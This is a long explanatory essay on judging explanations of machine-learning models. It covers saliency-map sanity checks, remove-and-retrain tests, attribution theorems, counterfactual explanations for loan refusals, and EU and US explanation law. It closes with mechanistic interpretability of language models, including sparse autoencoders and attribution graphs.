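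Plain saliency maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes slopes but sets negative ones to zero on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that picture by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods' pictures resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Such pictures are convincing because edges outline the object people expect to see.

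With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomization, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that the correlation with the original ranking fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was random. The outline remains visible because the method multiplies slopes by the pixels' differences from the baseline, so the attributions partly reproduce the input image. With a black baseline, a handwritten digit on a black background stands out even in a network that has learned nothing.

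Passing the test means only that the heat map depends on the weights. A program that converted the weights into random speckles would also pass. Users can run a quicker check by generating the heat map for a wrong answer. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so neither map can explain why the network chose one label over the other.

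### Removing the top features and retraining

If a heat map is right, removing the highlighted pixels should make the network less accurate. The simplest test is to cover those pixels with a uniform colour and run the same network again. But the altered images are unlike any the network was trained on, and that alone may make it less accurate, even if the covered pixels didn't matter.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses because images with covered pixels look unfamiliar to it. The network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were covered at random. New networks trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels covered reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images' unfamiliar look.

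They therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, then do the same with 30, 50, 70 and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered set.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster.

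Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. They ranked the features in the worst order, with the useless ones first. Removing features in this order without retraining the model lowered accuracy fairly quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

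On three large image collections, plain saliency maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine attributions from 15 noisy copies of each image, one by averaging the squared attributions and the other by taking their variance, did much better. The test takes a lot of computation. It required 1,350 training runs, five for each combination of 18 methods, five removal levels and three collections.

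ROAR can also give a low score to a true explanation, because the retrained network may not use the same features as the original. Suppose the bank's data include the "missed a due date" column from the earlier example, which always matches late payments, but the model uses only late payments. Removing late payments and retraining would not reduce accuracy, because the new model could use the other column. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and test several removal levels partly to catch the sudden drop in accuracy when every copy of the information is gone.

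A more basic problem is that ROAR measures how useful the removed features are for predicting the label, which may have little to do with how the model uses them. If a faulty model relies on a useless feature, a true explanation will rank that feature first, but removing it will not lower the retrained model's accuracy. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a ranking with no information about the model can score better than one with some.

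They also showed that the problem arises with real images. Blurring a heat map can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. Networks retrained on bird photographs with half the pixels removed at random were right 71.0% of the time, compared with only 28.2% when the missing half was a single randomly placed rectangle. Neither kind of removal used the model. Scattered gaps leave most of the bird recognisable, while a large rectangle can hide it completely, so ROAR favours methods that highlight compact patches.

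### Planting a known shortcut

On ordinary tasks, nobody knows what the correct heat map looks like. One solution is to train a network whose reasons are known in advance. A developer could add a small white square to most of the training photographs of cats. If adding the square to a photograph of a dog makes the network classify it as a cat, the network has learned to rely on the square, and a good explanation method should highlight it. The developer should then repeat the test on a network trained without the squares, and the method should not highlight them.

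*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used a similar idea. Each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. Plain saliency maps and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and the results looked clearly different from those for a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passed a version of the test it had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because many photographs contain only one prominent object, so a method that finds edges will seem to highlight the right thing for any network, while images with two objects allow the maps to differ more.

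This makes the randomisation results less conclusive, but tests with planted shortcuts have limits too. The developer knows where to look, and a small square is about the easiest shortcut for a heat map to show. A method that finds the square may still miss a shortcut spread over the whole picture, such as the sepia tint mentioned earlier. Someone can also build a model so that its explanations look harmless.

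### Comparing methods on the same prediction

Another test is to run several explanation methods on one case and check whether they give the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They often disagree, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem in 2022. Selbæk and Hammer cite this work as evidence that such disagreement is routine.

Some disagreements arise because the methods answer different questions. For the loan applicant with both high debt and late payments, there are at least three reasonable ways to measure each feature's effect:

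| Calculation | Debt | Late payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the problem from this applicant's file | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Add the problem to a clean file | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Shapley value, compared with a clean file | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The applicant's risk is 60%, compared with 10% for someone with a clean file, so the difference is 50 points. Removing late payments lowers the risk by 40 points and removing debt lowers it by 30, which adds up to 70. The sum exceeds 50 because 20 points of risk arise only when both problems are present. Removing either problem eliminates those 20 points, so the first row counts them twice. The second row leaves them out, and the Shapley values split them equally between the two problems.

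All six numbers are correct. An applicant who wants to know what paying off the debt would achieve needs the 30, while someone who has to divide up the full 50 points needs the 20. When two methods disagree, the first step is to check what each one calculates. If they are meant to answer the same question, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because methods can share a fault. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which uses it.

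Even a single method can give conflicting rankings when features overlap. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the bank trains its model twice on data that include both late payments and the matching "missed a due date" column. The two models are equally accurate, but one relies mostly on late payments and the other mostly on missed due dates. A faithful ranking has to change between the models, so it isn't stable, and keeping the same order for both would be wrong about one of them. The bank can avoid the conflict by reporting the two columns as tied. That leaves the ranking incomplete, but it would be more useful to most readers of a credit report.

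### What an attribution can't reveal about nearby cases

People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail badly for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete, as described earlier, if its attributions add up to the prediction's difference from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

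A model with income as its only input shows how the failure arises. Suppose an applicant earns 50,000, and the baseline is an income of zero:

| Income | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 40,000 | 32% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 52,000 | 29.6% | 31% |

Completeness requires income to have the same attribution in both models, 30 − 40 = −10 points. But earning slightly more lowers the applicant's risk in model A and raises it in model B. Nobody could tell from the attribution which model the bank uses.

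The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two conditions:

- The feature can vary around the case in question, and some of the baseline cases lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

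Then, for any two ways the model might behave near the case, any rule for telling them apart from the attribution satisfies

lowest detection rate ≤ highest false-alarm rate

where both rates cover all the models the user might be facing. A coin toss achieves equality, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing. The proof constructs a model with any desired behaviour near the case and any desired attribution, by changing what the model does far away.

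This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets. They checked whether explanation methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. But the image tests treated single pixels as features, and few users would want to know how brightening one pixel affects the output.

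The theorem doesn't make attributions wrong as a way of dividing up a difference from a baseline. It also leaves several ways to answer questions about nearby cases. For linear models, all the usual methods work, and for very small changes, the gradient is reliable. For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than some known slope L, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε (epsilon) when a feature changes by up to δ (delta). With n random queries, the chance of detecting it is

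1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. If L is 1, ε is 1% and δ is 5%, five queries give a 92% chance. Checking ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee also requires a limit on the slope, which may be hard to establish for a large network. Still, anyone who only wants to know whether one change would alter one decision can make the change and run the model.

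### Rebuilding predictions from an explanation

If an explanation describes how the features affect the model's output, a reader should be able to predict that output from the explanation alone. Selbæk and Hammer applied this idea in their September 2026 study, described earlier, by building curves from attributions. For each SHAP curve, they sorted training cases by the feature's value, divided them into 20 groups of about equal size, and joined the groups' average attributions. They then rebuilt the prediction for a new case by adding one value from each curve to the average prediction.

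In the loan example, if all four kinds of applicant are equally common and SHAP fills in unknown features independently, it gives high debt 12.5 points for the applicant with both problems and 7.5 for the applicant with debt only, an average of 10. The average for late payments is 15. Rebuilding the predictions from these averages, starting at the average risk of 30%, gives 5, 25, 35 and 55%, the same as the best additive fit shown earlier. These predictions capture 93% of the variation in the original risks. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, a related method called partial dependence gives the best possible sum of single-feature curves.

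They also checked that the score depends on what the explanation contains. When they shuffled the values within each SHAP curve, the share of variation captured fell from 80% to −42%, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone.

The same approach can test other measures of explanation quality. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts and recorded how often each measure scored the intact version higher. Faithfulness correlation, which changes random sets of features and compares the effect on the output with the attributions, did so 98% of the time. Their own measure did so 97% of the time. Infidelity, which uses small random changes to the input, scored the intact explanation above the shuffled one only 35% of the time. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few features were right about a third of the time. A high score on those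 two measures is therefore no evidence that an explanation is true to the model, although a short explanation may be easier to read.

The earlier comparison of how well the predictors ranked real outcomes covered eight data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. It also included a linear model and a predictor built from LIME:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
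| Predictor built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.883 |
| Predictor built from LIME | 0.845 |

They think these results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to use a transparent model, because the opaque model is more accurate and its SHAP curves predict the outcome almost as well as the additive model does. But an explanation can predict the outcome well without being faithful to the model. The linear model, which wasn't fitted to the opaque models, has a higher AUC than the predictor built from LIME. The SHAP curves also miss a fifth of the variation in the predictions people would receive from the opaque model, while an additive model's curves show everything it computes. The table supports keeping the opaque model if the extra 0.017 of AUC matters more than a complete account of each decision.

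The test has other limits. It uses one curve per feature, so it can't credit an explanation for describing interactions between features. Averaging hides errors that cancel out across individuals, so a good score doesn't show that a particular applicant's explanation is right. All 13 real data sets are tables, and the researchers excluded another because one model's curves were bad enough to dominate the averages. An explanation spread over forty features could also score well, although few people could use it.

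## Giving reasons to the person affected

Someone who has been refused a loan usually wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what would get them the loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed answering with a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the decision. This can help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Checking the explanation only requires running the model again on the changed input, so the method also works on opaque models.

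### Finding the nearest input with a different decision

The program starts from the applicant's data x and looks for altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the prediction the applicant needs, and d is the distance between the real and altered data. The program raises λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. With a neural network, it can use gradients, as in training, but it adjusts the input rather than the weights.

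Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by a typical spread:

d(x, x′) = sum over k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the training cases from that feature's median. Suppose it is 10,000 for income and 8 points for the debt-to-income ratio, and a refused applicant would get the loan by earning 6,000 more or by lowering the ratio by 12 points. Dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 0.6 and 1.5, so the program reports the change in income.

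Measuring distance by adding absolute changes also keeps explanations short. One change of 2 units is nearer than four changes of 0.8, which add up to 3.2. If the changes were squared before adding, the four would be nearer, at 2.56 against 4.

The formula fails for some yes-or-no features. If fewer than half of applicants have late payments, the median and the MAD are both zero, so the formula divides by zero. A more general weakness is that the MAD measures how much applicants differ from one another, not how hard a feature is to change. Incomes vary widely, for example, but few people can readily raise theirs by 6,000.

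In one of Wachter and colleagues' tests, a network predicted law students' grades from their race, entrance-exam score and earlier grades. For some students, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white. They could not act on that, but it would be valuable evidence in a discrimination complaint. Someone contesting a decision may therefore need a different counterfactual from someone planning a new application.

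### A refused applicant with nothing to change

For the loan applicant with high debt and late payments, clearing the debt would leave the risk at 30%, and the lender would still refuse the loan. If distance is the number of features changed, the nearest counterfactual is therefore the same file without the late payments. But those payments have already happened, and the applicant can change only the debt.

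A useful letter would give the date when the late payments stop counting. If the bank looks back two years, for example, the applicant could wait until the payments are more than two years old. The counterfactual is also useful if the payments were wrongly recorded as late, because it shows that correcting the record would reverse the decision.

The applicant with late payments alone is in the same position, so nobody this bank refuses can do anything except wait or dispute the record. The model's complete transparency doesn't help them. Berk Ustun and colleagues showed in 2019 how to check any linear model for refusals that applicants can't reverse. The user lists the changes that people can make, and a solver either finds the easiest set that would reverse the refusal or proves that there is none. A lender could run the check on past applicants before it uses a model.

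### Realistic changes and several options

A program that changes features one by one can suggest impossible combinations, such as five more years of employment at the same age. Some methods avoid this by accepting only altered cases that resemble real ones.

Changing one feature can also change others. In a 2020 example from Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, a bank approves a loan if salary + 5 × savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. Going by the formula alone, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if this person saves 30% of any extra salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 is exactly $225,000. The raise in the standard counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary. Calculating the smaller raise requires knowledge of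 cause and effect that the model doesn't contain.

Following the advice also does not necessarily make the borrower more likely to repay. For example, moving a debt into a partner's name would improve the borrower's file without improving their finances.

Because the bank can't know which change is easiest for an applicant, it can offer several. DiCE, a method that Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues published in 2020, searches for a set of counterfactuals and rewards differences between them. For two counterfactuals at distance D, the reward is 1 − 1 / (1 + D)². It is zero if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3. Solon Barocas and colleagues pointed out in the same year that the bank still chooses which changes to suggest, and could, for instance, favour those that involve buying its own products.

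### Advice that fails after retraining

The search stops as soon as the decision changes, so the advice tends to put people just inside the limit. Suppose retraining shifts each applicant's predicted risk up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Advice that only just brings an applicant's predicted risk down to the bank's 25% limit then fails about half the time. The failure rate drops to about 16% if the target is 23%, and to about 2% if it is 21%, but lower targets require the applicant to do more.

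In 2020, Kaivalya Rawal and colleagues proved a trade-off between how much a person must change to follow advice and the chance that a model update invalidates it. In 2021, Emily Black and colleagues retrained deep networks from different random starting points, or with one training case left out. They found that counterfactuals often stopped working, and that those requiring larger changes weren't reliably safer. Advice held up better where the network was confident and its output changed slowly around the suggested input.

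How often advice fails depends on the model, the update and the time that passes, so there is no general failure rate. A lender can measure its own rate by testing whether this year's model would approve last year's rejected applicants if they had followed the advice they were given. In 2025, Giovanni De Toni and colleagues found that even methods designed for robustness can fail over time as the world changes, which matters because some advice takes years to follow.

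A change of policy has the same effect. If the bank lowers its risk limit from 25% to 15%, the loan applicant who waited for a clean record is refused again because their risk is 20%. The bank could promise to honour its advice until a stated date, which would move the risk of a policy change from the applicant to the bank.

### What EU data protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

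A company that sells credit scores can't avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to its customers. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2023 that a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 15 of the GDPR created a right to an explanation, because the word appears only in a non-binding part of the regulation. Wachter and Mittelstadt were among those who thought it did not, and they proposed counterfactuals that companies could offer whether or not the law required them to. The CJEU (2025) ruled in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that Article 15 does create this right. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025)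 reports that a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment of her credit.

The customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025). In the judgment, the court added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

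The bank could write something like this to the loan applicant: "We used your debt and your payment record to estimate your risk of default at 60%. We refuse loans at 25% or more. If you had cleared your debt, the risk would have been 30%, and we would still have refused. If you had made no late payments, it would have been 20%, and we would have approved the loan."

A transparent model makes this letter easy to write and check, but giving the applicant only a page of the model's curves and coefficients would not satisfy the court. Attributions of 20 points for debt and 30 for late payments are probably not enough either, since the applicant can't tell from them what would have changed the decision. A single counterfactual about late payments comes closer, but it omits that the bank also used the debt.

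The words "actually applied" also suggest that an explanation has to be faithful. The false account in the first section, which added 10 points for debt and 20 for late payments, matched every decision but did not describe the bank's procedure. It would probably fail the court's test if someone discovered the discrepancy.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about someone based on a high-risk AI system. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those used to check individuals' creditworthiness.

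Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes from this that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR right to an explanation does. Article 86 should therefore be useful mainly when a person makes the decision with the help of an AI system.

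When a person makes the final decision using a model's output, explaining the model is only part of the task. If a loan officer sees a predicted risk of 20% but refuses the loan because of something in the interview, a counterfactual explanation of the prediction would be false as an explanation of the refusal. The bank has to record what the officer relied on, because no explanation method can reconstruct it afterwards. A transparent model or a faithful attribution can help describe the system's role if the bank also gives the officer's own reasons.

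Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the general date set by *Article 113* of the Act, and the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change this. But the amendments postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. They also exempt systems already in use before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

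Article 86 formally applies now, but a refused borrower would struggle to use it. The borrower could argue that a credit model is already "listed in Annex III", as the article requires. But the exemption for existing systems covers every credit model in use today, which suggests that the article doesn't yet apply to them. The second reading seems stronger, and it would make December 2027 the earliest realistic date for using the article, with a later date for old models that nobody redesigns.

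French law goes further for decisions by public bodies. If the person asks, the body must disclose the parameters of the processing and, where appropriate, their weighting, as applied to the person's own situation. The rule also covers algorithms that only assist an official. A point score meets this requirement with almost no changes, but the person would learn nothing from the weights of a neural network.

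### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, these must be the principal reasons and must be specific. A lender can't merely state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

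The commentary lets lenders choose how to find the principal reasons in a credit score. They can look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with all applicants, or compared with those who only just passed. Take the earlier point score for the loan example, which gives 1 point for high debt and 2 for late payments and refuses at 2 or more. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the applicant with both problems compares as follows:

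| Comparison group | Excess points for debt | Excess points for late payments |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Those who only just passed | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

With the first group, the letter would list late payments and then debt. With the second, it would list only late payments, because everyone who barely passed also has high debt. Both methods are acceptable, but only the second avoids suggesting that clearing the debt would help.

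Point scores and additive models suit this rule well, because the lender can read each factor's contribution from the model. With an opaque model, the lender needs an attribution, such as Shapley values, and has to know that it is accurate. A counterfactual may not satisfy the rule. Suppose an applicant's risk is 26%, mostly because of late payments, and one more year at the same address would lower it to 24%, enough for approval. The nearest counterfactual is the extra year at the address, even though late payments are the principal reason for the denial. Regulation B also doesn't require lenders to tell people what to change.

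The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued two circulars on complex models. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), a law firm's summary of the first, explains that lenders had to give specific reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In a footnote to that circular, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. In the second, CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist of common reasons on its sample forms where those reasons were inaccurate or too vague.

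The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for complex models. A lender that can't identify its principal reasons therefore still risks breaking the law, but it no longer has the bureau's written view of how the rules apply to such models.

### Trade secrets

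Companies often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law used to generally let them refuse access for this reason, but the Dun & Bradstreet judgment makes that rule illegal under EU law, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes the information contains a trade secret must now take the matter to an authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

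The conflict is often smaller than companies suggest, since the court did not require them to hand over the algorithm. The sample letter above contains the bank's limit and three predictions, but no weights or code. Wachter and colleagues saw it as an advantage of counterfactuals that they explain a decision without revealing the model's internals.

Enough counterfactuals can still reveal the model, because each one lies close to the boundary between approval and refusal. Suppose a lender's maximum debt ratio rises linearly with income. Its refusal letters tell an applicant earning 40,000 that a ratio of 30% would have been low enough, and an applicant earning 30,000 that the limit was 20%. A competitor with both letters can draw the line and predict every decision. For a linear rule with 20 features, it would generally take 20 letters. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2020 that attackers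 can also use counterfactuals to train close copies of more complex models. A lender takes little risk by explaining each real decision once, but letting anyone request unlimited counterfactuals online is close to publishing the model.

Small transparent models are the hardest to keep secret. Two or three letters giving applicants reasons would reveal the whole loan table, so a company that earns money from a secret formula has a reason to prefer an opaque model. This is one argument for the proposals to require transparent models where they are as accurate as opaque ones.

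Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether an explanation is true. The applicant can see whether the lender used the right data but can't rerun the model. An authority with access to the model could test a counterfactual in seconds. Checking a list of principal reasons takes longer, because the authority must also know which comparison group the lender used and how it handled overlapping features.

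## Reading the inside of a trained language model

A good language model completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The earlier attribution methods would probably give most of the credit to "capital", "state" and "Dallas". But they wouldn't show whether the model first placed Dallas in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or had memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". The two small loan networks in the first section raised the same problem, because they gave identical predictions by different routes. The route can affect how a model answers questions nobody has tried, and finding it requires looking at the model's internal activity.

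Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. Like other post hoc methods, it does not reduce the model's accuracy, but it takes labour and computing power, and so far it leaves large parts of any model unexplained.

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it twice. First, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a small standard network, the MLP, processes each token separately. The term "neurons" in a language model usually refers to the hidden units of its MLPs.

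### Neurons with several meanings

The obvious first step is to see which texts activate each neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. That same year, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the about 307,000 neurons in the older GPT-2 XL. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanation captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

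The leading explanation for this was superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, contrast real networks with an ideal one, in which each neuron would respond to a single feature, such as the colour red. A network that needs more features than it has neurons can instead give each feature its own pattern across several neurons, and let the patterns overlap. Three features can share two units like this:

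| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two values by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, and setting negative numbers to zero leaves only A. When A and B are both present, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87, and A and B each read as 0.5, half their true strength. So the scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. If each feature independently appears in 1% of texts, about 0.03% of texts contain two or more.

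A neuron can respond to several features without superposition, which is when a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose one neuron in a loan model computes debt plus late payments and another computes debt minus late payments. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are only two features for two neurons.

### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders, which XNNTab and M-CBM also use, are meant to pull overlapping features apart. One of them turns the activity x at one place in the model into a much longer list f of feature strengths, and then rebuilds x from that list:

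- encoder: f = max(0, W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)
- decoder: x̂ = W₂f + b₁
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. The first part of the loss measures how far the rebuilt activity x̂ is from the original, and the second penalizes active features, so most features stay at zero for any given token.

In the three-feature example, an encoder that uses the rows of the table as its weights recovers A with a strength of exactly 1. At λ = 0.1, this gives a loss of 0.1, while a strength of 0.95 gives a lower loss of 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975. Training therefore leads to a strength that is 5% too low. Some later designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalizing strength, but their reconstructions are still imperfect.

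Bricken and colleagues broke down the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which was which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. A language model describes each feature from the texts that activate it most, much as GPT-4.1 named concepts from images in M-CBM. Another model uses that description to predict the feature's activity on other texts, and the match between predicted and actual activity serves as a score.

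Labels based on the strongest examples can make a feature seem more specific than it is. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's 2026 overview, gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. A good average score doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned, because autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can score about as well as those for trained models. The randomisation tests exposed the same problem in heat maps.

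A stronger test is to change a feature and watch the output. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they fixed it at ten times its highest normal strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes about, but weaker evidence about ordinary answers, in which no feature is ever that strong.

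### Tracing the route to one answer

A dictionary of features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing this and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. Train a transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLPs will output from what goes into them. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.
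2. Run one prompt through the original model. Record how strongly each token draws on the others, and how far the transcoder's predictions are from the real MLP outputs.
3. Build a replacement for this prompt only, with features in place of the MLPs, the attention pattern held fixed, and the recorded errors added back. It gives exactly the same output as the original.
4. Work out how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the contributions simply add up.
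5. Drop the weak features and links, label what remains, and group similar features by hand.

The result is an attribution graph. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital, and both groups fed into features for saying "Austin". A direct link also ran from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined the two-step route with a memorised shortcut. The researchers then replaced the Texas activity in the original model with activity for California, and the model output "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the graph alone, because the replacement layers could use a route that the original model doesn't.

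Anthropic's team said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort to understand. The method takes the attention pattern as given, so the graphs don't show why the model attended to the tokens it did. The added-back errors appear in the graph as contributions that nobody can interpret. These errors are large enough that, on a smaller model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time when it ran without them.

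### Simple probes and missing computation

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether a dictionary of features helps with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The team compared classifiers built from a few autoencoder features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of message that weren't in its training data. The autoencoder classifiers could fit the training data but did clearly worse on new kinds of message. Training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap, and the team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

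The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts cites a similar result in *Methodological disaster zone*. Sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for finding concepts inside models and using them to steer the output.

These results weaken the case for using a dictionary when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. But a dictionary can also turn up features nobody expected, which researchers can then check by other means. The DeepMind test didn't measure this ability, which probes lack because they need labelled examples of a concept somebody has already thought of.

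It is also hard to tell how much a dictionary leaves out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activity at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Tracing a circuit takes autoencoders at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse. In the replies, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed in general but noted that it is difficult to convert the drop in prediction quality into an equivalent amount of computing.

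The usual way of reporting an autoencoder's reconstruction error makes it look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers delete the activity at one layer, and is 2.2 when they replace that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder is said to have "recovered" 98% of the loss. But deleting the activity damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison, and a 0.2 increase in loss may be larger than a generation of improvement in training.

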